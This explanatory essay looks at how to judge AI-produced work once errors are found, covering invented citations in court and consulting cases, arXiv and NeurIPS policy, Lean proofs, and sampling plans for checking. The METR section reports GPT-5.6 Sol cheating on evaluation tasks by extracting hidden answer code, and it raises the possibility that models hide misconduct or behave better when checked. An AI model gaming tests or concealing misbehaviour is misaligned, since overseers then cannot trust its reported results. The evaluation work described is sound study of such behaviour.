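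When asked to turn a written proof containing a false factorisation into Lean, GPT-6 Astra found the correct factors and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. This showed that the theorem was true, but anyone who took it as a check on the written proof would have missed the error. A valid Lean proof is weaker evidence that the original argument was correct when the model that wrote it is better at repairing arguments.

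Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most prominent result. In September 2026, the company announced a proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order *m* using another function's derivatives up to order *m* + 4. The corresponding Lean results are weaker because they need derivatives up to order *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound on a term involving pressure, using a different argument.

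They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the mismatch does not undermine the main theorem. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma in other work, because Lean has checked only the version with *m* + 5. She would have to check the paper's version herself or use the weaker version that Lean checked.

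Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This worst-case result rules out a translator that is always faithful, but it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate, and *Paper2Lean* got 95.7% of its items right.

A Lean check also provides no evidence of how the model reached a result. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. A reader could reasonably accept one of the theorems and still doubt that the model would solve the next problem as easily.

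### What is left for a person to read

Lean still saves a great deal of work, because a person doesn't have to follow the proof to know that the formal statement is true. For the two-dimensional complex, Shen and colleagues extracted the 24 definitions that determine what the main theorem means, out of 4,550 in the theorem and the files it depends on. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites Kallel and El Louadi, who found that the statements people had to check in another release of AI-written results were also a small fraction of the proof.

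A proof checker has at least two detection rates. It catches practically every faulty step in a formal proof but no errors in the choice of statement to prove. Averaging the two rates would be misleading because the result would depend on how many errors of each kind there happened to be. A team that has eliminated faulty steps should spend its remaining time checking that it chose the right statement.

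The slip in the medical notes is an error of the second kind, since the model's arithmetic is correct but it reports the wrong quantity. The team could make this easier to catch by requiring every note to list the relapse rates in both groups and the difference between them as the absolute reduction. A program would then calculate 40 − 30 and reject the figure of 25. The reviewer would still have to look up the trial to confirm that 40 and 30 were the right numbers, but she could do that for many more notes in a day than she could check in full.

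## What courts, publishers and clients do with the rest of the work

People who receive a piece of work can seldom recheck all of it, so when they find something false, they have to decide what to do with the rest. Courts have long faced this problem with human witnesses. Their traditional answer was the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"), which modern courts apply less strictly than it sounds.

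### The maxim in court

In *Kinard v. United States*, a 1980 case from the District of Columbia, Judge Harris traces the maxim to a common-law rule that barred anyone convicted of a felony from testifying. Perjury was a felony, so convicted perjurers could not testify at all. The defendant, charged with attempted petty theft, asked for a jury instruction based on the maxim because police officers had given conflicting testimony. The trial judge refused, partly because the standard instructions on credibility already covered discrepancies. The defence lawyer still pointed out the conflict to the jurors, and they convicted.

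Courts that still use the maxim have narrowed it. *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), a jury instruction proposed in a New York criminal trial, applies only if a witness has intentionally testified falsely about a material fact. Even then, jurors "may" disregard the testimony but don't have to, and the instruction's heading allows them to accept the evidence "in Whole or in Part". In the Alabama case *Childs v. State*, the court rejected a broader instruction because a false statement may be a mistake, and a mistake doesn't justify disregarding the rest of the witness's testimony.

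Because the maxim requires intent, it covers only falsehoods whose cause could affect the rest of the testimony. A witness who lies about one thing is willing to lie, which could affect anything she says. If she misjudged a distance because it was dark, the darkness affects only her account of what she saw in it. In 1822 the US Supreme Court justice Joseph Story suggested a way to tell lies from mistakes. When someone says something false about a matter he could hardly be mistaken about, such as the country of his birth, it is difficult to believe that he was being honest.

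Some courts reject the maxim altogether. LiveLaw's *Entire Testimony Of Witness Cannot Be Discarded* (2019) reports that India's Supreme Court reaffirmed that the maxim does not apply there. In *Criminal Miscellaneous Application No. 200 of 2019* (2019), Pakistan's Supreme Court reconsidered that country's similar position after a witness apparently committed perjury in a murder case. The case had led to a death sentence that was later overturned. The judges thought the "deeper issue" was what the courts had encouraged by refusing to apply the maxim in criminal cases.

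Another reason to discard a liar's testimony is to discourage other witnesses from lying. This can justify throwing out evidence that is probably true. Oaths and penalties do not deter a language model, so with AI-generated text any deterrent has to work on the people who submit it.

### An expert's declaration in Minnesota

Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent in the run-up to an election with the aim of influencing the result. Christopher Kohls, who makes AI-generated political parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared one, sued in federal district court in Minnesota to block the law (*Kohls v. Ellison*). The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with sworn declarations from two professors who study misinformation, Jeff Hancock of Stanford and Jevin West of the University of Washington.

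Hancock's declaration cited two articles that don't exist and named the wrong authors for a third. He had drafted it with help from GPT-4o and had not noticed that the model invented the citations. He stood by all his claims, including those the false citations were supposed to support. Ellison asked to file a corrected version. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes that version as identical except for the references. The plaintiffs objected that if Hancock had not read his own declaration closely enough to spot fictitious articles, all of it was in doubt.

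On 10 January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded Hancock's whole declaration and declined to consider the corrected version. She accepted that he was qualified and that his mistake was unintentional, and she did not find that any of his claims about deepfakes were wrong. She wrote that she could not accept false statements in a sworn declaration "even if the propositions are substantively accurate".

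The judge's first reason was that an expert who signs under penalty of perjury gives the court grounds to trust him, and Hancock had removed those grounds by citing invented sources. He normally ran the citations in his academic articles through reference software but had not done so for this declaration. Her other reasons would apply even if every claim in the declaration were true. Invented sources waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and courts had already penalised lawyers for citing them, so she saw no reason to treat an expert more leniently. The ruling therefore went further than the New York instruction, which applies only to intentional falsehoods.

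The judge excluded Hancock's entire declaration because of his error but kept West's, although West was also testifying for Ellison on the same subject. The plaintiffs had challenged West's declaration on other grounds, for instance that it contradicted a book he had published in 2020.

The exclusion did not change who won. In a second *Kohls v. Ellison* order issued the same day (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025), Provinzino refused to block the law while the case continued. She held that Kohls had no standing to sue, because the law did not cover his labelled parodies, and that Franson had waited too long. She noted that the experts' opinions were "largely irrelevant" to that decision. A judge who needed Hancock's evidence to decide the case would have had more reason to look for a way to keep part of it.

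The plaintiffs had already won on the declaration, and they appealed on standing and delay. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the decision on those two points on 9 February 2026. The court later declined to rehear the case, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The appeal did not test whether two invented articles should disqualify a whole declaration.

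### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In the next case, the client kept the work. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose welfare payments for missing their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. A journalist asked about the report's references that August, and the letters in the department's *Documents released under FOI* record what happened next.

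The report credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she had never written, and cited an article by Carolyn Adams that did not appear to exist. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. According to the journalist's query, the report used that article to support a point about software design, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Someone would have to read the article to find a mistake like that, so correcting the title would not fix it.

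Deloitte had used generative AI in three parts of the work. The department had agreed to the first, helping to analyse the system's computer code. The other two were publishing tasks, in which AI was used to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte acknowledged that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that Deloitte's staff had apologised without telling it that AI was the cause.

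The staff had also assured the department that the errors were confined to poorly transcribed citations and references. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the firm's report and an accompanying statement. The review found errors in the report's summary of a Federal Court case, *Amato*, apparently the case that the staff had summarised with AI. The staff's first account was therefore too narrow, and the additional errors were in another task where Deloitte had used the same kind of tool.

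In September, Deloitte sent the department corrected documents and said that none of the changes affected its findings or recommendations. Its letter lists corrections to the references, the case summary and the writing, along with a new disclosure that AI had helped to analyse the code. It does not mention anyone repeating that analysis. Deloitte may be right about the computer system, since those findings did not depend on a legal scholar's books. But repeating the code analysis would have given stronger evidence for them than Deloitte's assurance does.

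Christopher Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who had spotted the errors, disagreed with Deloitte. He noted that the corrected report sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones. To him this suggested that the original claims were never based on any particular source, and he did not think readers could trust recommendations built that way. His evidence does suggest that someone wrote the claims first and looked for sources later, which is poor practice, but claims written that way can still be true.

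Without first settling this, the department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, because that payment was for a report of professional quality and because Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Neither reason required the department to show that a finding was wrong.

### NeurIPS and arXiv

Publishers handle more papers than a court or a single client, and two of the best known in AI research have responded differently. NeurIPS was reacting to a study by GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated text and false citations. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers accepted for the 2025 conference and found false citations in at least 53. Some of these citations were to papers that did not exist, and others altered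 the details of real papers, for example by adding authors or guessing a first name from an initial.

The conference's board argued that wrong references don't necessarily invalidate a paper, since some authors might only have asked a model to format a real reference. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, said citations matter more than this implies, because AI experiments are notoriously hard to reproduce and references let other researchers trace a claim back to something they can test. He also said that about half of the 53 papers were probably AI-generated or written with heavy use of AI, which would make formatting errors a less likely explanation for their wrong references.

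In May 2026, Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a stricter policy, 404 Media reported. arXiv will ban authors for one year if their submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. His examples of such evidence included invented references, a chatbot's offer to make changes, and a note for the author to fill in a table with real numbers.

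Each author is responsible for the whole paper, and one offence is enough. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator first has to flag the paper and a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Dietterich set out the rule in a thread on X instead of on a formal arXiv page, though he also explained it in an interview with *Nature*.

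Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) collects some of the objections to the rule. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked how an author could verify a citation in a language that only a co-author reads. Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher at the Donders Institute, called the rule much too strict, because papers are long and even good ones may contain a stray piece of pasted text, and because the requirement for peer review never expires. The title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* gives another objection.

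The rule was still part of arXiv's policy in October 2026, when the site added a limit of two submissions per author per month. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. The Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying an article in *Nature*, says that in May arXiv banned a group of authors over false references. Neither report gives the number of bans. ArXiv is testing language models to screen submissions, but Dietterich said it was still far from using them.

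### What a false citation is evidence of

Dietterich calls a paper with a false reference unverified, while the NeurIPS board declines to call it wrong. These positions are compatible, although they seem to conflict, because an unverified paper may still be correct.

A false citation is poor evidence about a model's other abilities. To cite a paper from memory, a model has to reproduce an exact combination of names, title, journal and year, and if it doesn't know the combination, it can easily write a plausible one. It doesn't need that kind of recall to summarise a document the user supplied or fix a program the user can run. Someone who catches a model inventing references should doubt other details it recalls, such as quotations and case names, before doubting its code.

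The citation is much better evidence about the author, because an invented reference is easy to catch. Anyone who looks up the title will discover the problem in a minute. If a check for such errors has a detection rate of *d*, finding one in finished work multiplies the odds that nobody made the check by

1 / (1 − *d*)

Suppose half of all authors look up their references and catch 95% of the invented ones, while the other half look up nothing. Suppose also that both groups' drafts are equally likely to contain an invented reference. If a finished paper contains one, the probability that its author didn't check references rises from 50% to about 95%.

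The slip in the medical notes is much weaker evidence that nobody reviewed the work. If a typical reviewer who reads a note without opening the trial catches 20% of misstated risks, finding one raises the probability that nobody reviewed the note from 50% to only 56%. A client should be slower to accuse the team of carelessness over such a slip than over a cited trial that never took place.

The formula also helps assess the objections to arXiv's rule. Anyone reading the main text would notice a chatbot's offer to make changes, so *d* is close to 1. In a long appendix that few authors reread, *d* is lower, so Ambrogioni has a point that a stray sentence there proves less. Miller's example weakens a different step in the argument, because when co-authors divide up a paper, a false reference in one person's section is little evidence of whether another checked the experiment. ArXiv still holds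 them all responsible, which gives each an incentive to check the others' work, whether or not the experiment is sound.

A paper's results may be right even when clearly nobody checked its references. Suppose serious errors affect the results of 5% of papers whose authors check their references and 15% of papers whose authors don't, and that a model puts an invented reference in 30% of all drafts. Finished papers that still contain an invented reference would then have wrong results about 14.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for those without one. An editor would be justified in looking harder at the first group, but about 85% of those papers would still be sound.

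How much of the paper to set aside also depends on the other evidence for it. ArXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 manuscripts a day, so they have to rely on authors to check their own work. A NeurIPS paper has had at least three reviewers, who may have found good reasons to believe its results. But in 2025 NeurIPS told its reviewers to flag invented references, and they still let through at least 53 papers containing them, so the board can't assume that reviewers read everything carefully.

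### Whether papers with false references are worse

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of false references. The researchers tried to match 111 million references, from 2.5 million papers, to real publications. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they used the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and attributed the later increase to invented titles. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. The method can't prove that a particular reference is invented, so a publisher would need to check each one by hand before penalising anybody.

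The table gives the estimated share of invented references in August 2025. It also compares the growth, in percentage points, of the share of papers with a few unmatched references and the share with at least half unmatched.

| Collection | Invented references | Growth in papers with up to 10% unmatched | Growth in papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3.6 | 0.1 |
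| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| SSRN (social science preprints) | 1.91% | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 1.4 | 0.02 |

Most of the growth is in papers where nearly all the references are real, so a publisher that rejected every paper with a false reference would reject many that otherwise look ordinary.

Models produce false citations at a far higher rate than published papers contain them. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9% to 91.4% of model-generated citations were false. The rate in papers is lower partly because many authors find their own references and partly because others catch the false ones. So the number of false citations that reach print depends heavily on what authors do, as well as on the model.

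ArXiv's moderators rejected manuscripts with invented references disproportionately often. Among 30,981 rejected manuscripts, the share of references that were invented reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the share in accepted manuscripts. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got through moderation. If the 4.5-fold difference and the 78.8% estimate apply to the same period, rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references and 21% of the invented ones.

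The moderators weren't systematically checking reference lists, so they were probably rejecting many of these manuscripts for other faults. That fits Dietterich's view that an unchecked reference is a sign of wider neglect. The rejections could also reflect the authors' inexperience. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than researchers who wrote comparable papers, and moderators may be quicker to reject newcomers' work for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct.

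*HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of ACL computational linguistics conferences, found a similar pattern. Suspect references were more common in submissions released as preprints than in accepted papers, so peer review was filtering some of them out. But only about 20% of submissions were public, and the study assumes the rest were similar. It also notes that reviewers may have rejected the papers for other weaknesses, and it did not assess their quality.

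Other results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that invented references are only loosely related to quality. Among biomedical journals, they were most common in the least influential tenth and rarest in the most influential tenth, with no steady trend in between. When the researchers followed bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. If reviewers were noticing them and then finding deeper problems, authors would presumably have removed more of them.

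There is better evidence that the problem extends to the rest of the reference list. In papers with invented references, the real references were more skewed towards prolific and highly cited authors than those in comparable papers. The invented references had the same bias, which suggests that a model had recommended many of the real ones too. A reader who finds one invented source therefore has a reason to check whether the others support the claims attached to them. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often real sources fail to support those claims, but they think this is more common than inventing a source, and harder to detect.

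Neither study shows that papers with false references have worse results, because neither checked the results. Rejection is a poor measure of whether results are correct, since a moderator can reject a correct paper for being trivial and accept a wrong one that looks competent. A direct test would take papers with and without false references, matched by field and by the authors' experience, and have reviewers who hadn't seen the references recheck the data or proofs. The test would need about 560 papers in each group to detect a difference as large as the invented one above (14.5% against 9.2%).

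### Runs in which a model cheated

Researchers who test models face a similar decision when a model gets some of its answers by cheating. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced it in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives models software tasks and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

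METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
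| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

How researchers count cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if the four count as failures, 50% if the researchers discard them, and 70% if they count as successes. METR's estimates differ by more than this because the cheating affected several long tasks, which provide the most information about a capable model's time horizon.

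Discarding the doubtful runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. If it cheated mainly when a task was too hard for it, discarding those runs removes likely failures and makes the model look better than it is. If it cheated on tasks it could have solved, counting those runs as failures makes it look worse than it is. To find out which tasks it could have solved, researchers would have to close the loopholes and run the same tasks again. METR's usual method does at least measure something clearly defined, which is how often the model completed the task within the rules.

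METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It still used scores OpenAI had shared from other tests, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

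METR also treated the cheating as evidence about how the model behaves, separately from what it can do. It was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported other incidents, because this suggested the company would also notice worse misconduct. METR might become more concerned if a future model showed much less misconduct, since that model could have learned to hide it.

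## Setting a checking policy

Judges and publishers can decide what to do after they find an error, but a team that uses a model every day also needs a policy for the work it hasn't reviewed. The team can check everything, or check more where errors are more likely or would do more harm.

### Checking everything or checking by risk

A team that checks everything doesn't have to know where its model fails or rely on an estimated error rate, which may be wrong. It will also find kinds of failure that nobody predicted. This is clearly the right policy for some work. For example, a team should test every AI repair to a software flaw before installing it. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) describes an August experiment in which security researchers at 1Password had AI repair software flaws. In 49.3% of cases, the repair left at least one way to exploit the flaw.

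The American Bar Association chose the other approach in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which advises US lawyers on generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must review depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has already checked its summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate, though she remains responsible for the result.

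Checking everything can also make each check worse. Suppose the research team has 100 medical notes with a 30% error rate and 400 other notes with a 2% error rate. If the reviewer reads only the medical notes and catches 80% of their errors, she finds 24. If she reads all 500 notes in the same time and catches only 50% of the errors, she finds 19.

The work of checking reports became a problem for Google in 2026. Google pays outside researchers who report security flaws in its open-source software, and somebody has to investigate every report. In March it warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some of which described bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On 1 October it paused submissions about flaws in the products themselves. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes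 Google's explanation that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid. The pause doesn't cover reports about the software supply chain, reports already submitted or Google's other reward programs. The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool, had closed their program in January, around the time they received seven AI-generated reports in sixteen hours.

An opinion article in Observer argues that AI has made such reports easier to write but no easier to verify. If a genuine report is worth $2,000 to Google and investigating any report costs $100, investigating is worth the money only while more than one report in 20 is genuine. With the pause, Google saves that expense but also turns away people who have found real flaws. The research team is in a better position because it decides how many notes its model writes.

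### When a check pays for itself

The team can compare the expected cost of a note with and without a check. Let *L* be the loss from an error that nobody catches and *c* the cost of a check. An unchecked note has an expected loss of *pL*. A checked note costs *c* plus *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because the reviewer misses some errors. Checking is cheaper when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an uncaught error costs $500 on average (*L*), a check costs $30 (*c*), and the reviewer catches 80% of errors (*d*). Checking then breaks even at an error rate of *c*/(*dL*), or 7.5%. After the three bad medical notes, the team expected errors in 7.6% of the model's other notes, so checking one would save 0.076 × 0.8 × $500, or $30.40, just enough to cover the cost. After ten random notes came back clean, the estimate fell to 2.2%, and a check would save only about $9. Medical notes, with a 30% error rate, are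 well above the break-even rate, and each check on them saves $120.

The result depends heavily on *L*. If an error could cost $5,000, the break-even rate would fall to 0.75%, and the team should also check notes with a 2.2% error rate. *L* should include losses to everyone affected. A team that counts only its own refunds will check too little, because a patient or a client's customer may bear most of the harm.

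Cheap checks can be worth making almost everywhere. Looking up a cited paper might cost $1 and catch 95% of invented references. If an invented reference costs $5,000, the check is worth making when more than about one reference in 5,000 is invented, so even under a risk-based policy, someone would look up every reference.

A more thorough check is worthwhile only if it saves more than it adds in cost. Suppose the reviewer could catch 95% of errors by spending twice as long on each note, at a cost of $60. For medical notes, this would save another 0.3 × 0.15 × $500, or $22.50, for an extra $30. If each error cost $5,000 instead, it would save another $225, easily justifying the extra $30.

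The team can also withhold a note. If a correct medical note is worth $100 to the client, an unchecked one is worth −$50 on average, after subtracting $150 for expected errors. A checked one is worth $40, after subtracting $30 for the check and $30 for the errors the reviewer misses. The team should therefore check these notes or withhold them, even if the client is in a hurry.

Auditors use a similar approach. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the UK standard on audit sampling, an auditor who expects many misstatements may take a large sample or examine every item. The standard doesn't contain the cost rule. That rule leaves out things that are hard to price, such as a client's trust.

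### Checks that pay for what they reveal

A check can also provide evidence about unchecked notes. Suppose 400 notes outside medicine are waiting to go out. The team still gives a 20% probability to the general hypothesis, under which 30% of these notes contain an error, and 80% to the local hypothesis, under which 2% do. Checking all 400 would cost $12,000 and save an expected $12,160, a net gain of only $160.

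The reviewer would do much better to check ten at random and continue with the other 390 only if she finds an error. This policy has an expected gain of about $5,550. If the general hypothesis is true, she gains $90 per check on average and has a 94% chance of finding an error in the first ten. If the local hypothesis is true, she loses $22 per check and has an 85% chance of stopping after ten.

Some further checks can be worthwhile even after ten notes appear clean. Because this reviewer misses a fifth of errors, the expected error rate is then 2.5%, slightly above the 2.2% it would be with a perfect reviewer. Another check would save about $10, less than it costs, so ten more would lose about $200 if the team counted only the errors those checks caught.

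But the general hypothesis still has a probability of about 1.9%. If the reviewer found two or more errors in the second ten notes, checking the rest would be worth the cost. Averaged over all possible results, the chance of finding that many errors is worth about $1 for every note still waiting, or nearly $380 for the remaining 380. The second ten checks are therefore worth making, though they wouldn't be if fewer than about 200 notes were waiting.

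These calculations depend on the same two hypotheses as before, and they apply only to notes the reviewer picks at random. So a team whose model is still producing work should keep checking a small random share of it, including work that seems safe.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories have had the same problem for a long time, and in 1943 Harold Dodge published a method for deciding when to check everything and when to check a sample. He had already helped develop sampling tables at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the plan's two steps:

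1. Check every item until *i* items in a row are free of errors.
2. Then check only a fraction *f* of the items, chosen without bias. As soon as one contains an error, go back to step 1.

If the error rate is constant, step 1 lasts for an average of *u* items and step 2 for an average of *v* items:

*u* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ) / (*p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

*v* = 1 / (*fp*)

The inspector checks all *u* items in the first step and *fv* of those in the second. Dividing the number checked by the total gives

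share checked = (*u* + *fv*) / (*u* + *v*) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

The table shows what would happen if the team used *i* = 50 and *f* = 0.1, and the reviewer corrected every error in the notes she opened.

| Error rate | Average notes in step 1 | Average notes in step 2 | Share checked | Notes sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 1,000 | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 87 | 500 | 23% | 1.5% |
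| 4% | 167 | 250 | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 1,930 | 100 | 96% | 0.4% |

The team doesn't need to know the model's error rate to use the plan. When the model is doing badly, the reviewer rarely gets 50 clean notes in a row, so she keeps checking nearly everything. The long-run share of notes that go out with an error is therefore highest at a middling error rate of about 4%, where it reaches about 2.2%. Quality engineers call this maximum the average outgoing quality limit.

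The fraction of notes checked, *f*, determines how quickly the team would notice a sudden change in the error rate, *p*. Dodge suggested limiting the chance that sampling misses every bad item among the next *N*. That chance is (1 − *fp*)ᴺ. If the error rate jumped to 30%, a reviewer who checked one note in ten would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors over the next 100 notes.

The team can choose *i* to suit its costs. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 7.5%. At a rate of 7.5%, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would observe a rate of 6%. With *f* = 0.1 and *i* = 36, she would then check about half the notes. She would check more if the error rate were higher and fewer if it were lower.

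### Where the plan's assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every item has the same chance of an error and that one error doesn't make another more likely. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) describe such a process as being in statistical control. A language model may not be, because updates and earlier mistakes in a conversation can change its error rate.

Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits outgoing errors without this assumption, although the limit is different. With *k* = 1/*f*, it is

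(*k* − 1) / (*k* + *i*)

For *k* = 10 and *i* = 50, this comes to 9/60, or 15%, about seven times the earlier limit. Hryniewicz cites a 1965 paper by White that attributes the worst case to an "evil demon", who makes 50 good items while the inspector is checking everything, then only bad ones until she catches one. While she checks one item in ten, she catches the tenth bad item on average, so nine of every 60 items go out bad.

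Critics have called this case hardly realistic, and the team doesn't have to plan for it unless its model behaves better when someone is checking. A sudden jump from a low error rate to a high one is more plausible. If the reviewer is opening one note in ten at that point, an average of nine bad notes will go out before she catches the first. This average doesn't depend on the new error rate, though nine bad notes take longer to accumulate when the rate is low. If she catches only 80% of the errors in the notes she opens, the average rises to 11.5.

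Dodge's plan can also miss errors that occur together. If one conversation produces ten bad notes, a reviewer who opens each note with a 10% chance has a 35% chance of opening none of them. If she does open one, she then checks the notes that follow but not the ones before it. Hryniewicz describes a variation, proposed by Derman and his colleagues, in which the inspector picks one item at random from each group. If it is bad, she checks the rest of its group, including the items before it, before returning to full checking. The team could treat each conversation as a group.

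The plan also breaks down if the reviewer misses errors, because a note with a missed error counts towards the run of clean notes. Suppose 10% of notes contain an error and she catches half of them. She then finds errors in only 5% of the notes she checks, so she checks about 59% of all notes, and about 7% go out with an error. If she caught every error, she would check 96% of notes, and 0.4% would go out with an error. If she caught none, she would switch to sampling after 50 notes and never return to checking every note.

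A standard from ASTM (2011) includes a safeguard called checking inspection, in which the supplier rechecks a sample of the items that inspectors have already checked. The team could do something similar by having a second person look up the trial for one in ten of the reviewer's notes, without seeing her verdict.

Dodge's plan can also alternate often between sampling and full checking, since a single error brings back full checking. In 1951, Dodge and Torrey proposed more lenient plans. In one, the inspector keeps sampling after the first error and returns to full checking only if she finds another within the next *k* items, where *k* usually equals *i*. This plan reacts slowly to a sudden decline, so they proposed another version in which she also checks the four items immediately after the first error. Such a plan would suit a team that wants to avoid false alarms, but the original is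 safer after a known systematic failure.

### Rules for tightening and relaxing checks

Many companies inspect goods in batches. ASQ's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (2003), an American standard better known as ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, has three levels of inspection and rules for moving between them. It descends from a system that the US military developed during the Second World War to avoid inspecting every munition. Cook points out in a blog post about that system that such procedures have to be objective and usable without a statistician. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* gives the rules for moving between levels as follows.

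| Current level | What happens | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Inspectors reject 2 of 5 consecutive batches | Tightened |
| Normal | Inspectors accept 10 batches in a row | Reduced |
| Reduced | Inspectors do not accept a batch | Normal |
| Tightened | Inspectors accept 5 batches in a row | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 batches in a row remain at this level | Stop |

Suppose the team produces 200 notes a month and wants no more than 1% of them to contain an error. For batches of that size, the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a normal sample of 50 and a tightened sample of 80. Either way, the team would accept the batch if the sample contained at most one error. A batch with errors in 5% of its notes would pass about 28% of the time under normal inspection and 9% under tightened inspection.

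The tables work properly only with the switching rules. According to the chapter, users of the closely related international standard, ISO 2859-1, lose its protection against bad batches if they ignore its switching rules. After a bad month, a team might be tempted to keep using the reduced level's small samples because they take less work to check.

With monthly batches, the team would need at least two months to move to tightened inspection, which is too slow for a fault that may have arrived with an update. Under Dodge's plan, the team reacts after one bad note. But that plan has no point at which the team gives up, so the last row of the batch rules is still useful. A team that can't get out of full checking needs to fix the cause, use another model or have people write the notes.

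*MIL-STD-1916*, a later US military standard, has a stricter rule for relaxing inspection. Inspectors may return from tightened to normal inspection only after five consecutive batches pass and someone has corrected the cause of the errors. Correcting the cause matters because a run of clean batches can result from a change in the work. For example, the medical notes might look better for a month because clients asked about fewer trials that reported ratios.

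### When an error counts as an anomaly

People often describe their own mistakes as one-offs. Under the FRC's standard, an auditor may treat an error as an anomaly only if it is "demonstrably not representative" of errors in the items she is sampling from. The FRC expects this to be extremely rare. The auditor must reach a high degree of certainty through additional checks showing that the error doesn't affect the remaining items.

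An auditor who samples transactions must usually project the errors she finds onto the rest. If three of ten medical notes are wrong, she would project 30 more bad notes among 100 others on file. She must also investigate the cause of the errors and consider its effect on other parts of the audit. If many of the errors share a feature, such as a location or a period of time, she may check every item with that feature. Even an error that qualifies as an anomaly counts towards the total if nobody corrects it.

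These requirements put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an error is isolated, but they don't support discarding everything. An auditor who has divided the items into groups can project one group's results only onto that group and needs other evidence about the rest.

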